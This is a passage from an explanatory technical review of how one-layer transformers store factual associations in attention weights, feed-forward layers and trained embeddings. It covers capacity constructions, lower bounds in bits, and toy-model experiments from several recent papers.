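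The condition on m is usually easy to meet. When no two relations share an answer, C is at most S, and the average answer belongs to about S/D facts. If 50 countries in the table are in Africa, the layer needs at least about 50 neurons, but m·d ≥ S·R often already requires more.

### What the exchange costs

Both constructions can get every fact right, so a one-layer transformer can exchange attention weights for feed-forward weights. The number of weights each construction needs depends on the shape of the table. Multiplying the two conditions of the attention-only theorem gives the requirement that H·d_h·d be at least (S + R) times the larger of R and D. For the feed-forward layer, the corresponding product m·d only has to be at least S·R.

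| | S = 32, R = 32, D = 8 | S = 1,000, R = 10, D = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 1,024 | 10,000 |
| Attention-only storage, H·d_h·d | 64 × 32 = 2,048 | 1,010 × 500 = 505,000 |
| Feed-forward storage, m·d | 1,024 | 10,000 |
| Attention for copying when d = 10, H·d_h·d | 640 | 10,100 |

The number of weights is four times these products for attention and twice these products for the feed-forward layer. All the figures ignore constants and logarithms, so they are useful for comparing the two methods but not for choosing the size of a real model.

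For the table with 32 subjects and 32 relations, attention-only storage and feed-forward storage need nearly the same product. For the table with 500 answers per relation, attention-only storage needs about 50 times the product that feed-forward storage needs. The difference comes from D, the number of answers a relation can have, because the feed-forward layer does not have to add up the vectors of all those answers. If there are at least as many subjects as relations, the two products are close only when D does not much exceed R.

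The saving also depends on making d smaller, because the feed-forward route still needs attention for copying, and copying needs more parameters as d grows. At d = 10, copying adds 10,100 parameters to the 10,000 for storage in the larger table, still far below 505,000. At d = 500, copying alone needs 505,000, as many as storing all the facts in attention. By these formulas, a model whose embedding dimension already exceeds both R and D saves no parameters by storing the facts in its feed-forward layer.

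These parameter counts are for two particular constructions, and they don't prove that attention must need more parameters. A smaller attention layer may well exist, perhaps using the earlier design in which each relation has its own head. In the larger table, each answer belongs to about two subjects on average, so a head could hold the 1,000 facts of one relation with d·d_h not far above 1,000. With ten heads, H·d_h·d would be roughly 10,000, though Nichani and colleagues don't prove that this design works in their task, which has noise tokens and random embeddings.

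### A lower bound for any model

Nichani and colleagues also prove that no model can do much better than their feed-forward construction. They imagine a learner that sees a random table of facts, writes down a model of B bits, and later has to answer every question from those bits. To give every right answer a probability of 1, the learner needs at least

B ≥ S·R·log₂ D + (1 − c)·R·D·log₂(V/D)

bits, where V is the size of the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term is the cost of recording which of D possible answers each fact has. The second is the cost of recording which D tokens are the possible answers to each relation. The proof of the full formula requires S to be considerably larger than D, but the first term follows from simple counting for any table whose answers are independent and equally likely.

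For the table with 8 answers per relation, the first term is 3 bits per fact, or 3,072 bits in total. For the table with 500 answers per relation, it is about 9 bits per fact, or 90,000 bits in total. The feed-forward product of 10,000 corresponds to 20,000 weights, so each weight would have to store about 4.5 bits of this larger table. The attention-only version is wasteful here because each of its 2,020,000 attention weights would store less than 0.05 bits.

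The bound is in bits because counting weights alone can mislead. Other researchers have shown that a network can memorise N labels with about √N weights, but each weight then needs about √N bits of precision. Nichani and colleagues consider such networks unwieldy and impossible to learn at ordinary precision. In their own single-matrix construction, about log d bits per weight are enough.

Nichani and colleagues don't count the embeddings towards B because they treat them as fixed vectors, shared by the whole network and independent of the facts. If training could change the embeddings, they could hold some of the facts too, and the bound would have to include them. Nichani and colleagues also specify in advance which tokens are subjects and which are relations, so the learner doesn't have to separate them from noise.

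The bound limits how many facts the attention and feed-forward weights can hold in total, but it doesn't determine how those facts are divided between them.

### Smaller feed-forward constructions

The lower bound and the feed-forward construction agree up to logarithmic factors, but those factors are large. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, calculate that Nichani and colleagues' theorem requires about F·(log F)¹² weights to store F facts with F different answers. With a fixed number of bits per weight, the lower bound is about F·log F. For 1,000 facts, the first expression is more than a billion times the second.

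To close this gap, Dugan and colleagues split the feed-forward layer into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each input into a short code of roughly log F numbers, and the decoder expands the code into a d-dimensional vector that matches the right answer better than any other. Each encoder neuron is gated and computes (a·x)·σ(g·x). The vectors g are chosen at random, and the vectors a are solved for. The output depends linearly on a, so each fact gives one linear equation for each number in the code. With h neurons per number, each number has d·h unknowns, and for almost any set of inputs a solution exists once d·h reaches the number of facts. The encoder therefore uses about two weights per fact for each number in the code.

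The decoder is a random matrix, which works because random projections roughly preserve the dot products between vectors, even when they reduce many dimensions to a few. The minimum length of the code depends on how well the answers' embeddings can be told apart, a property Dugan and colleagues call decodability. It is the largest margin that a suitable choice of outputs can guarantee between every right answer and its closest competitor, after adjusting for vector length.

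The best output for an answer is not always the answer's own embedding. If "Paris" is at (1, 0) and "Tokyo" is at (2, 0), an output of (1, 0) gives Paris a score of 1 and Tokyo a score of 2. An output of (−1, 0) gives them −1 and −2, so Paris has the higher score.

In tests with random embeddings, this construction needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than that of Nichani and colleagues. Layers trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer weights than this construction. When Dugan and colleagues also trained the encoder and decoder by gradient descent, that gap shrank to about a factor of four. Decodability explained over 97% of the variation in required size for both constructed and trained layers. This suggests that the difficulty of separating the answers limits trained layers too, even if their weights work differently.

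In 2026, Garcia and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, found a much simpler construction. Each neuron computes two random comparisons, a·x and g·x, and multiplies them. Write φ(x) for the list of these m products. The output matrix is then a sum of outer products,

B = u₁φ(e₁)ᵀ + u₂φ(e₂)ᵀ + … + u_F φ(e_F)ᵀ.

This is an ordinary associative memory, except that it stores φ(eᵢ) instead of eᵢ. The dot product of φ(eᵢ) and φ(x) is approximately (eᵢ·x)², so the layer squares the similarities, which was already enough in the example with France. Building the memory requires no training or equation solving.

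A higher power is unnecessary for most purposes. An exact square would leave an error of about √(F/d³) from interference, while the limited number of neurons adds an error of about √(F/(m·d)). As long as m is smaller than d², the error from the limited number of neurons is the larger one, and a higher power wouldn't reduce it. Garcia and colleagues prove that for evenly spread random embeddings, the smallest margin is at least

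1 − c·√(F·log F/(m·d)),

where c is a constant. It stays positive if m·d is a sufficiently large multiple of F·log F. That matches the lower bound if every weight counts as a fixed number of bits. At limited precision, the construction needs one more logarithmic factor in the total number of bits.

With less even embeddings, the required size also increases with how much the inputs overlap, how much the answers overlap, and how often similar inputs have easily confused answers. It decreases as the signal gets stronger. A refined version chooses the comparisons by least squares instead of at random. At the same number of facts, this version needed 10 to 104 times fewer weights than the construction of Nichani and colleagues, but 6 to 10 times as many as a trained layer.

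Garcia and colleagues also prove that any feed-forward layer is equivalent to a memory of this general kind. Given enough inputs and the layer's outputs for them, the layer's response to any new input is a weighted sum of those outputs, with weights that depend on a suitable measure of similarity. The equivalence holds for whatever inputs one chooses, including inputs that have nothing to do with facts, so it can't show that a trained layer stores facts.

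### Noise from the attention layer

Trained attention is less exact than the attention Nichani and colleagues construct, so some information from irrelevant tokens reaches the feed-forward layer's input. Garcia and colleagues define the attention noise ceiling as the greatest distance, over all possible prompts, between the attention output and the exact vector under which the fact is stored. In their experiments, this ceiling rose with the number of irrelevant tokens in the prompt.

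The feed-forward layer still recalls the facts correctly if the margin is large enough to absorb this noise. A summary of *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, by Garcia, Liu and colleagues, puts the tolerable noise at about √(d/(F·log F)), ignoring constants. With d = 128 and 2,048 facts, this is about 0.09 for stored vectors of length 1. Storing more facts in the same dimension lowers the tolerance, so attention has to select more precisely even though it holds none of the facts.

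Dugan and colleagues had already found a related conflict between how many facts a layer stores and how well a transformer can use them. Whitening, a linear transformation that spreads out unevenly distributed embeddings, made their constructed layers up to 32 times smaller. But when they applied it to trained layers, a transformer retrieved a smaller share of the facts those layers held. The less usable layers were those whose output could change sharply after a small change in the input. Dugan and colleagues suspect that such layers make it harder to train the attention around them. Another possible reason, based on the noise bound, is that these layers turn small errors from attention into large errors in the answer.

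### Testing whether the transformer uses the layer

A transformer with an inserted feed-forward layer may answer correctly using facts stored elsewhere. If researchers freeze a layer that holds a table of facts and train attention around it on the same facts, attention could learn the table itself, leaving the layer unused. Accuracy on the training facts would be perfect whether or not the model used the layer.

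Dugan and colleagues measure what they call fact-adaptive accuracy. They train the transformer around a layer that holds one table of facts, replace that layer with one that holds a different table, and test the model on the new table without further training. If the old table pairs France with Paris and the new one pairs it with Tokyo, the model must answer "Tokyo". A model whose attention layers had memorised the old table would fail this test.

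Their task is simpler than that of Nichani and colleagues. Each prompt contains one key token among irrelevant tokens, and each key has one answer. There is no separate relation, so the model never has to combine two tokens. The transformer has one layer and one attention head, and its embeddings are frozen.

Even so, Dugan and colleagues had to change the transformer in four ways before it used the inserted layer reliably:

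- They gave the inserted layer the same embeddings as the transformer.
- They froze the normalisation step before the feed-forward layer, which rescales its input to a fixed length.
- They removed the residual connections, which would let information bypass the feed-forward layer.
- They fixed the value and output matrices of attention to the identity, so that attention could only pass on a weighted average of the vectors it read.

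In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues explain that fixing the value and output matrices prevents attention from becoming "an alternative fact store". In later experiments, Garcia and colleagues likewise removed the residual connection after attention and fixed these two matrices, because they found both changes necessary to make the model rely on the inserted layer.

The need for these changes suggests that training can store facts in attention even when the feed-forward layer holds every fact. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model could also fail the swap if its attention had adapted to quirks of the original layer without memorising any facts. Dugan and colleagues expect researchers will be able to relax the constraints.

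With the changes in place, the transformers reached a fact-adaptive accuracy of over 99% in tests with 256 to 16,384 facts. The required size of the feed-forward layer grew at about the same rate as the lower bound, both for trained layers and for those that Dugan and colleagues constructed. Layers built by the method of Nichani and colleagues became impractically large as the number of facts grew. When Garcia and colleagues required perfect accuracy on up to 8,192 facts, their refined construction needed at most three times as many weights as a trained layer, and 15 to 63 times fewer than Nichani and colleagues' construction.

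Dugan and colleagues also applied the test to the books-and-authors task in which Garcia and colleagues later changed a tenth of the facts. The model has to predict every word in this task, not just the author's name, so they also had to add a small trainable component for ordinary language next to the frozen fact layer, with a router that sets how much each contributes, and make attention's computation of queries and keys more flexible. Each book title and author's name was a single token. When they swapped in a layer that assigned different authors to the books, the model named the new authors with over 99% accuracy, and its loss on the other words rose by only about 3%.

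## Experiments on trained toy models

The constructions do not show what training does, so researchers have trained small models on tables of facts. They wanted to see how many facts gradient descent can fit into a given number of weights, and which weights store them. The results show the number of facts more clearly than their location.

### How many facts fit

Nichani and colleagues first trained single memories outside a transformer. They trained one matrix, and separately one feed-forward layer with ReLU neurons, to map N random input vectors each to its own random output vector. For each size of memory, they searched for the largest N at which accuracy still reached 99%. To store more pairs, d² had to grow in proportion to N log N for the matrix, as did m·d for the feed-forward layer. With only 32 possible answers, m·d had to grow only in proportion to N. The lower bound in bits explains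 the difference, because recording one of N answers takes log₂ N bits, while recording one of 32 always takes five. The sizes needed in training therefore did not include the high powers of logarithms that appear in the proofs.

The main experiment used the full task, with prompts of 32 tokens. Nichani and colleagues described the shape of each one-layer transformer by its number of heads H and two ratios, α = H·d_h/d for attention and β = m/d for the feed-forward layer. A model has 4αd² attention weights and 2βd² feed-forward weights. The usual transformer shape has α = 1 and β = 4, which puts a third of these weights in attention. They increased d to make a model larger without changing its shape.

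The tables had as many relations as subjects, and every relation had its own eight possible answers. Each model trained for 16,384 steps on batches of 1,024 new prompts, and the researchers kept the best result from three learning rates. They used binary search to find the largest table that the model could recall with at least 99% accuracy. For a wide range of shapes, the number of facts the model could recall grew linearly with its total number of weights. Changing the number of heads to 4 or 16 did not change this trend.

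Linear growth within one shape doesn't show which component holds the facts. Attention and the feed-forward layer both grow with d², so the line would be straight even if one of them held everything. Nichani and colleagues ran a better test by varying the two components separately on a fixed table of 1,024 facts, with 32 subjects, 32 relations and eight answers per relation. Models with fewer feed-forward weights still reached an accuracy near 1 if they had more attention weights. Extra feed-forward weights could also make up for fewer attention weights, but only down to a minimum amount of attention. Nichani and colleagues attribute this minimum to the theorems' condition that H·d_h be at least about S + R, which is 64 here.

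This is good evidence that training can use attention weights in place of feed-forward weights, as the theorems allow. It doesn't show where a model with plenty of both stores its facts. Nichani and colleagues suggest that such a model can use both at once, and leave it to future work to test whether a particular fact is in one or the other.

They repeated the experiment with two other kinds of table. In one, each relation had as many possible answers as there were subjects (D = S). In the other, the number of subjects was the square of the number of relations (S = R²). They report the same general trend in both cases but don't say whether attention-heavy shapes stored fewer facts per weight than the others. The theorems give little reason to expect that they did. With 32 subjects and 32 relations, attention-only storage needs the same product H·d_h·d whether each relation has eight answers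 or 32. With 256 subjects, 16 relations and eight answers, the product is 4,352 for 4,096 facts. Attention should store fewer facts per weight when D is much larger than R, which is not the case in either kind of table.

The tables with S = R² are a stricter test of the condition on H·d_h. They contain R³ facts, but H·d_h would have to grow with the number of subjects, R². In a model of fixed shape, d would then also grow with R², and the number of weights with R⁴. If trained models needed as large an H·d_h as the constructions do, the number of facts should have grown more slowly than the number of weights. Nichani and colleagues saw roughly proportional growth, so either the condition didn't matter at the sizes they tested, or the trained models picked out the subject with a smaller H·d_h than the constructions need.

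### Attention without a feed-forward layer

In *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025) prove that a transformer with one attention layer, no feed-forward layer and freely chosen embeddings can store at least H·d_h + d associations, each pairing a complete prompt with an arbitrary next token. The prompts can be of any length. An earlier bound by Sadegh Mahdavi and colleagues guaranteed only H(d_h − 1) + 1 associations and required prompts of at most d tokens.

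The proof starts from the heads' outputs just before the output matrices W_O are applied, which form a list of H·d_h numbers for each prompt. The residual connection acts almost like another head and adds d more numbers. Dana and colleagues show that suitable embeddings and query-key matrices make these lists linearly independent for up to H·d_h + d prompts, meaning that no list is a weighted sum of the others. One can then choose any final vector for each prompt and solve linear equations for the output matrices that produce them all.

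Dana and colleagues guarantee far fewer associations per weight than Nichani and colleagues do. A layer with d = 32 and H·d_h = 64 has 8,192 attention weights. For this layer, Dana and colleagues guarantee 96 associations, or one for every 85 weights. Nichani and colleagues guarantee a table of 1,024 facts, or one for every eight weights, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Much of the gap comes from how precisely each proof specifies the output. Dana and colleagues fix all d numbers of the final vector for every prompt, so each association adds d equations. They need this precision because their main theorem concerns reproducing whole probability distributions over the next token. Nichani and colleagues only require the right answer to get the highest score.

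If only the highest score matters, d can be as small as 2, with the answers spaced around a circle. By the theorem of Dana and colleagues, about eight attention weights per association are then enough. However, with 400 answers on the circle, the right one scores only about 0.0001 higher than its neighbours, so the model would need very precise weights.

The two theorems also cover different prompts. Nichani and colleagues can add up votes because no two relations share an answer, a pattern that Dana and colleagues can't rely on because their guarantee has to hold for arbitrary prompts and answers.

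Dana and colleagues assigned a random next token to each of the 2,500 ordered pairs of tokens from a vocabulary of 50. The pairs resemble facts about 50 subjects and 50 relations, where all the relations share the same set of possible answers. Adding up fixed votes can't store such a table in general, but in this model the last token produces the query, so it can control where the model attends.

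Trained models stored far more pairs than the theorem guarantees. With 20 heads and both d and d_h equal to 10, the theorem guarantees 210 pairs, or about 10% accuracy including lucky guesses. Measured accuracy grew linearly with the number of heads, as the theorem suggests, but with a much steeper slope. It also grew with the square of d_h. In larger models, with a vocabulary of 200 and d = 50, it grew only linearly with d_h, and Dana and colleagues suspect that training difficulties in low dimensions made the earlier growth look quadratic. The guarantee was nearly accurate only for very small models with d = 2 and a vocabulary of 10, where the number of stored pairs grew about 1.3 times as fast as the theorem guarantees.

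From the larger runs, Dana and colleagues infer that the number of associations may grow in proportion to H·d² when d_h equals d. Since a layer of that shape has 4·H·d² attention weights, the number of associations per weight would be constant, as it was in Nichani and colleagues' experiments. The low count in the theorem would then come from the method of proof, not from a limit on attention.

Dana and colleagues also compared their attention-only model with one that had a single attention head, a feed-forward layer, and the same embedding dimension and number of parameters. The attention-only model's accuracy grew linearly with its size, unlike the other model's, and it was better at memorising by the end of training. Dana and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the feed-forward layer has the greater capacity and was simply harder to train. They found the same pattern in larger models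 and in models with five layers.

The training settings make the comparison hard to interpret. Each model was trained for 4,096 steps, a quarter as many as Nichani and colleagues used. The learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.05, starting at ten times the highest rate in their experiments, although both teams used the Adam optimiser. A different rate might have helped the feed-forward layer more than attention. Still, the result shows that the component that is easier to train can store more in practice, even if the other could hold more in principle.

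### Capacity depends on the training

The same problem affects any measurement of capacity, because a failed training run doesn't prove that the model was too small. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) measured capacity using unusually long training and a wide search for good settings. Their one-layer transformer had a single head and received only a subject and a relation, without noise tokens. Training changed its embeddings along with its other weights. For tables of 45 to 49,920 random facts with three relations, the researchers looked for the smallest d at which the model recalled every fact.

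Each run lasted up to 40,000 steps after a warm-up, and every step used the whole table. When Basareh and colleagues drew random batches instead, an unlucky batch could undo much of the progress, and the model seemed to need a larger d. The choice of which settings to tune mattered even more. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required d grew roughly as the number of facts to the power 0.75. When they also tuned the learning-rate schedule and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, the required d grew only logarithmically and reached 19 for the largest table.

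Nichani and colleagues tuned only the learning rate. They also used a fixed number of prompts, so each fact appeared less often as the number of facts grew, from about 16,000 times with 1,024 facts to about 1,700 times with 10,000. Their counts of stored facts are therefore safer to treat as lower bounds than as limits, and the exact rate at which attention and feed-forward weights can replace each other could change with better training.

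Basareh and colleagues separate the embeddings from the attention and feed-forward layers, but don't separate those two layers from each other. At 49,920 facts, the two layers had only 4,617 parameters, about 1% of the total. Storing the table in them alone would take about 152 bits per parameter, far more than a standard 32-bit number can hold, so the trained embeddings must have held most of the information. Counting all parameters, the models stored 2.0 to 2.2 bits per parameter for tables of 1,560 facts or more.

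This division depends on the shape of the table. In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but varied the number of subjects and relations. With 9,216 subjects and one relation, a d of 6 was enough, and the layers had about 500 parameters by their formula. With 144 subjects and 64 relations, there were far fewer embeddings to train, and d had to rise to about 46. The layers then had about 26,000 parameters and the embeddings about 10,000.

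Extra layers helped less than extra width. At d = 8, a one-layer model recalled up to about 730 facts and a 16-layer model about 4,850, less than seven times as many. The deeper models used more of the available training time and trained less stably, so Basareh and colleagues think longer training might raise their capacity.

### Joining old feed-forward weights to new attention

A model's capacity is weak evidence of where training stores a particular set of memories. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, tested where memories are stored by combining weights from two stages of training. They trained the model to predict each next bit in 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits. Since the bits were random, the model could do better than chance only by recognising a sequence from its beginning and remembering how it continued. Each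 sequence's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, so some appeared much more often than others.

Nguyen and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with attention followed by a three-layer feed-forward network. After 40,000 steps, they replaced the training set with new random sequences and trained for another 40,000 steps. The models then recalled the new sequences well but had forgotten the old ones. The researchers combined the final attention weights with the feed-forward weights saved just before the data changed, and tested these hybrids on the old sequences without further training.

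The hybrid recalled the old sequences better than chance, which is 50% for bits. Nguyen and colleagues describe the size of the recovery only as "above-chance", but the recovery shows that the old feed-forward weights held information about the old sequences and that attention trained on different sequences could still use it.

The result leaves open whether attention also stored some of the information. If the hybrid performed worse than the original model, the drop could have come from losing memories in the old attention weights or from a mismatch between components trained at different times. The reverse swap, which combines the old attention weights with the new feed-forward weights, would help separate these explanations. Above-chance recall of the old sequences would show that attention had stored some of them too, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report this test.

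There is other evidence that attention learned something general. One test used a simple linear classifier to identify 1,000 sequences from the attention layer's output. The model had never trained on these sequences, yet the classifier's accuracy passed 80% early in training and kept rising. With the feed-forward network's output, accuracy stayed well below 50% and later fell. Most attention heads read from a fixed set of positions, regardless of the sequence or how much of it the model had seen. Attention therefore gave the feed-forward network a description of the sequence so far, in a form that also worked for new sequences.

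To test whether this description helped with storage, Nguyen and colleagues copied the model at many points during training, froze each copy's attention and trained only its feed-forward weights on new sequences. Copies from later in training memorised the new sequences better, especially in large models. Accuracy was also higher when the classifier could identify sequences more easily from the attention output. This may explain why the models learned the second training set faster than the first. After the change, the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some sequences after seeing them only once.

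Nguyen and colleagues also varied the width of the feed-forward network while keeping d fixed. Performance fell substantially when the width was less than d, but increasing it beyond d helped only slightly. Attention did not make up for a narrow feed-forward network, but this was not a full test of whether one component could replace the other, because the number of attention weights was fixed for each d.

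The task probably favours storage in the feed-forward network, because random bit sequences have no subjects or relations. In a table of facts, "France" has its own token, and a head's value-output matrices can map that token directly to "Paris" and the other answers about France. The bit sequences all use the same two tokens and 100 positions. A head that reads fixed positions with fixed weights only adds up one contribution from each bit, so it can't attach a new output to a particular combination of bits, whereas the feed-forward network can. Finding the memories in the feed-forward network is therefore weaker evidence about facts than it would be in a task where attention could easily have stored them.

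### Why feed-forward layers learn fixed associations first

When either attention or feed-forward layers could learn an association, the component with the clearer training signal may learn it first. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) studies a task that contains two kinds of association. For example, the word after "to" may be "the", which is common in any text, or "Mary", if that name appears earlier in the same text. The link from "to" to "the" is fixed, so the model can store it in its weights, but it has to read "Mary" from the prompt.

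In Chen and colleagues' artificial version, one trigger token stands in for "to". Each prompt has its own target token, like "Mary", and all prompts share a generic token, like "the". Each time the trigger appears, either the target or the generic token follows it, with equal probability. The prompt ends with the trigger, and the model must predict the next token. They trained a transformer with two attention layers, two feed-forward layers and frozen embeddings on prompts of 256 characters.

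The trained model gave the generic token a probability of about one half, as the data required. When the researchers removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the prompt's own target a probability of about 0.98. The removed layer had supplied the generic token, and attention had learned to find the target. Attention in the second layer read only from places where the target followed the trigger, not from those where the generic token did. The model learned the generic token within the first few training steps, well before it could find the target.

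Chen and colleagues explain this order with a simpler model that has one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer, both starting at zero. They calculate the effect of a single gradient step on m training prompts. Let V be the size of the vocabulary, α the probability of the generic token, and η the learning rate. For the feed-forward layer, the generic token's lead over the other tokens is about

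η·α, with an error of up to about η·√(log V / m).

For attention, the lead is only about

η·α / V,

and its error shrinks below this value only when m is at least of the order of V, ignoring logarithms. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, attention would therefore need thousands of prompts to learn reliably what the feed-forward layer can learn from relatively few.

The difference comes from what each layer receives at the start of training. The feed-forward layer reads the last position, which always contains the trigger, so every prompt changes the same weights in the same direction. Attention is still untrained, so it averages over the whole prompt. These averages come mostly from unrelated tokens, and the averages for two prompts overlap by only about 1/V. A higher learning rate for attention would strengthen both the signal and the noise.

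Once the feed-forward layer predicts the generic token, the gradient trains attention to reduce the remaining error. Chen and colleagues prove that, in the simplified model with unlimited data, the next gradient step makes attention favour positions just after the trigger. Among these, attention gives more weight to positions with a possible target than to those with the generic token.

Attention can still learn the fixed association in a model without feed-forward layers. When Chen and colleagues trained such a model, its value matrix stored both kinds of information, in different parts. They analysed this with a single matrix that receives the target and has to predict either the target or the generic token. The part of this matrix with the smallest nonzero singular value, which amplifies its input least, stored the generic token. Deleting that part removed the generic token from the predictions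 and left the target. They prove this for a case with two possible targets. As in the experiments of Nichani and colleagues, the remaining component learned what the missing one would otherwise have stored.

This explanation doesn't extend directly to facts. The feed-forward layer can learn to predict the generic token without attention because that token depends only on the last token of the prompt. A fact depends on a subject that usually comes earlier, so the feed-forward layer can't learn it until attention moves the subject's information to the last position. When the relation comes last, the explanation implies at most that the feed-forward layer will quickly learn which answers are common for that relation. This would fit the early stage in which models answer from the relation alone.

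Chen and colleagues group factual recall with reading from the prompt, because the model has to combine a subject and a relation. They tested factual recall on Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion weights. Given "Madrid is located in", the model assigned "the" a probability of 0.50 and "Spain" only 0.08. They then approximated some feed-forward matrices by keeping only the largest singular values. The probability of "the" fell to 0.03, and that of "Spain" rose to 0.30. The parts they removed had favoured a generic continuation over the fact. The fact could have been stored in the remaining feed-forward weights, in attention or in the embeddings.

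### Learning to query a frozen memory

If the feed-forward layer already stores the facts, attention only has to learn to retrieve the right one. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) studies how attention learns this when the prompt doesn't name the relation. Each prompt contains two subjects with their answers, followed by a third subject. The model first has to identify the relation that the examples share and then give the third subject's answer.

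Huang and colleagues construct a feed-forward layer that stores every fact as a subject, a relation and an answer. Given the sum of the embeddings for any two of these parts, the layer returns the third. They freeze this layer and train only the attention weights.

Suppose the prompt is "Astrid, Singapore, Diana, Malaysia", followed by a third person. Astrid was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia, while Diana was born in Malaysia and lives in Singapore. The right relation is "born in", but "lives in" pairs the same people and countries the other way around. If attention gives all four tokens equal weight, their sum contains no information about who goes with which country.

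The solution is to give one pair more weight than the other. The neurons in this layer square their inputs, so each person adds to a relation's score the square of the total attention on that person and the country the relation assigns to them. The table shows how much Astrid and Diana add to each relation's score. The third person adds the same amount to both scores if neither relation assigns them one of these two countries.

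| Attention on Astrid, Singapore, Diana, Malaysia | Score of "born in" | Score of "lives in" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |

More generally, if the four weights are v₁ to v₄, "born in" leads by 2(v₁ − v₃)(v₂ − v₄). The lead is positive when attention gives more weight to either person than to the other, and more weight to that person's own country than to the other country.

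In the simplest case, with three subjects, three answers and every possible relation between them, Huang and colleagues prove that training reaches this pattern in two stages. Attention first learns to ignore the third subject and the end token and to spread its weight evenly over the two examples. The model then can't distinguish the right relation from the reversed one, and the gradient is zero because the two pairs play identical roles. A small random change to the weights breaks this symmetry, and training then increases the difference between the pairs. Once the model has named the relation, the remaining step is easier because attention only has to add the third subject to the relation for the feed-forward layer to return the answer.

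Attention can learn this from very few examples because the positions it learns to combine are the same for all facts. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the relations, the required number of examples grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of subjects. In their experiments, eight training prompts were often enough for the model to identify the relation with high accuracy, and whenever it identified the relation correctly, its final answer was also correct.

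The same pattern appeared with a trained feed-forward layer. Huang and colleagues first trained attention and the feed-forward layer together to complete facts from any two of their parts, then froze the feed-forward layer and trained attention on the prompts with examples. With eight subjects and 64 relations, attention again favoured one pair over the other. With 512 relations, a similar pattern appeared for prompts with three examples.

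This version still can't show that training tends to store facts in the feed-forward layer when they could be stored elsewhere. The model's attention has query-key matrices but no value-output matrices, so it can only output a weighted average of its input embeddings. The embeddings are also frozen at random values. The feed-forward layer is therefore the only place to store the facts, apart from whatever the query-key matrices could hold.

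## Trained embeddings as a third place for facts

The parameter counts of Basareh and colleagues imply that trained embeddings can hold most of a table of facts, but they don't show how. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, by Shauli Ravfogel, Gilad Yehudai, Joan Bruna and Alberto Bietti, describes one way in detail. A subject's embedding can contain all the answers about that subject, so the feed-forward layer only has to select the one that answers the prompt.

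A "geometric" memory differs from an associative memory. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) compares an associative memory to a lookup table that lists each country next to its neighbour. A geometric memory is more like an atlas, where the countries' positions show which ones are adjacent. Ravfogel and colleagues study random facts, which have no overall pattern to summarise, but in their model too, the position of a subject's vector determines the model's answers about that subject.

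### How the selector works

Ravfogel and colleagues study a task in which each prompt is a subject followed by a relation. All relations share one set of answers, and within a relation every subject has a different answer. They prove that, for S subjects and R relations, a one-layer transformer can recall all S × R facts with an embedding dimension of 6R log₂ S + 1 and a feed-forward layer whose width is proportional to R log S. With a slightly larger embedding dimension, R attention heads can select the answer instead of the feed-forward layer.

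The proof gives every answer a code, a list of 6 log₂ S numbers, each 1 or −1. A subject's embedding consists of the codes of its R answers, one after another, followed by a 0. A relation's embedding is all zeros except for the relation's number in the last place. Attention adds the two embeddings.

For example, Astrid was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia. Each country's code is shortened here to two numbers: (1, 1) for Singapore and (1, −1) for Malaysia. "Born in" is relation 1 and "lives in" is relation 2. The table shows, step by step, how the model processes the prompt "Astrid lives in".

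| | "Born in" block | "Lives in" block | Last number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Astrid" | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0 |
| Embedding of "lives in" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |
| Sum after attention | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 2 |
| Penalty for the block | 2 | 0 | |
| Block after the feed-forward layer | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | |

The feed-forward layer first computes a penalty p for each block, which is twice the difference between the last number and the block's own number. It then replaces every number v in the block with

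σ(v − p) − σ(−v − p),

where σ is ReLU. If p is 0, the result is v itself. If p is 2 or more, both terms are zero, because v is only 1 or −1. Adding up the blocks leaves (1, −1), which gives Malaysia a score of 2 and Singapore a score of 0. These steps take two successive rows of neurons, one more than a feed-forward layer usually has.

Diana, who moved the other way, has the same two codes in the opposite order, and the same layer produces the correct answers for her. No sum of fixed contributions from subject and relation can store these four facts. The feed-forward layer contains no information about either woman, so adding a third person to the table would require a new embedding but no change to the layer.

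With only two answers, codes of two numbers are enough. A larger table needs codes long enough to tell all the answers apart. The right answer's code scores 6 log₂ S against itself, and the proof shows that the codes can be chosen so that no other answer scores more than 4.5 log₂ S. For S = 4,096 subjects, the right answer scores 72 and the others score at most 54.

If every pair of subject and relation has its own answer, the model doesn't need a selector. France's embedding can have a code for France in its first half and zeros in its second, and the embedding of "capital" can have zeros in its first half and a code for "capital" in its second. The output embedding of "Paris" consists of both codes, so adding the vectors for France and "capital" gives exactly the vector for Paris. This requires an embedding dimension of only 6 log₂ S + 6 log₂ R. In this version the facts are in the output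 embeddings of the answers, not in the embeddings of the subjects.

### Where the parameters go

The feed-forward layer is small because the embedding table, rather than the layers' weights, stores the facts. Suppose the number of subjects rises from 1,000 to a million while the number of relations stays at ten. The logarithm of the number of subjects doubles, so the embedding dimension in the main construction rises from about 600 to about 1,200, and the feed-forward layer needs about four times as many weights. The embedding table gets a thousand times as many rows, each twice as long, and grows from 600,000 numbers to 1.2 billion. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total number of parameters is still proportional to the number of facts, as it is with frozen embeddings.

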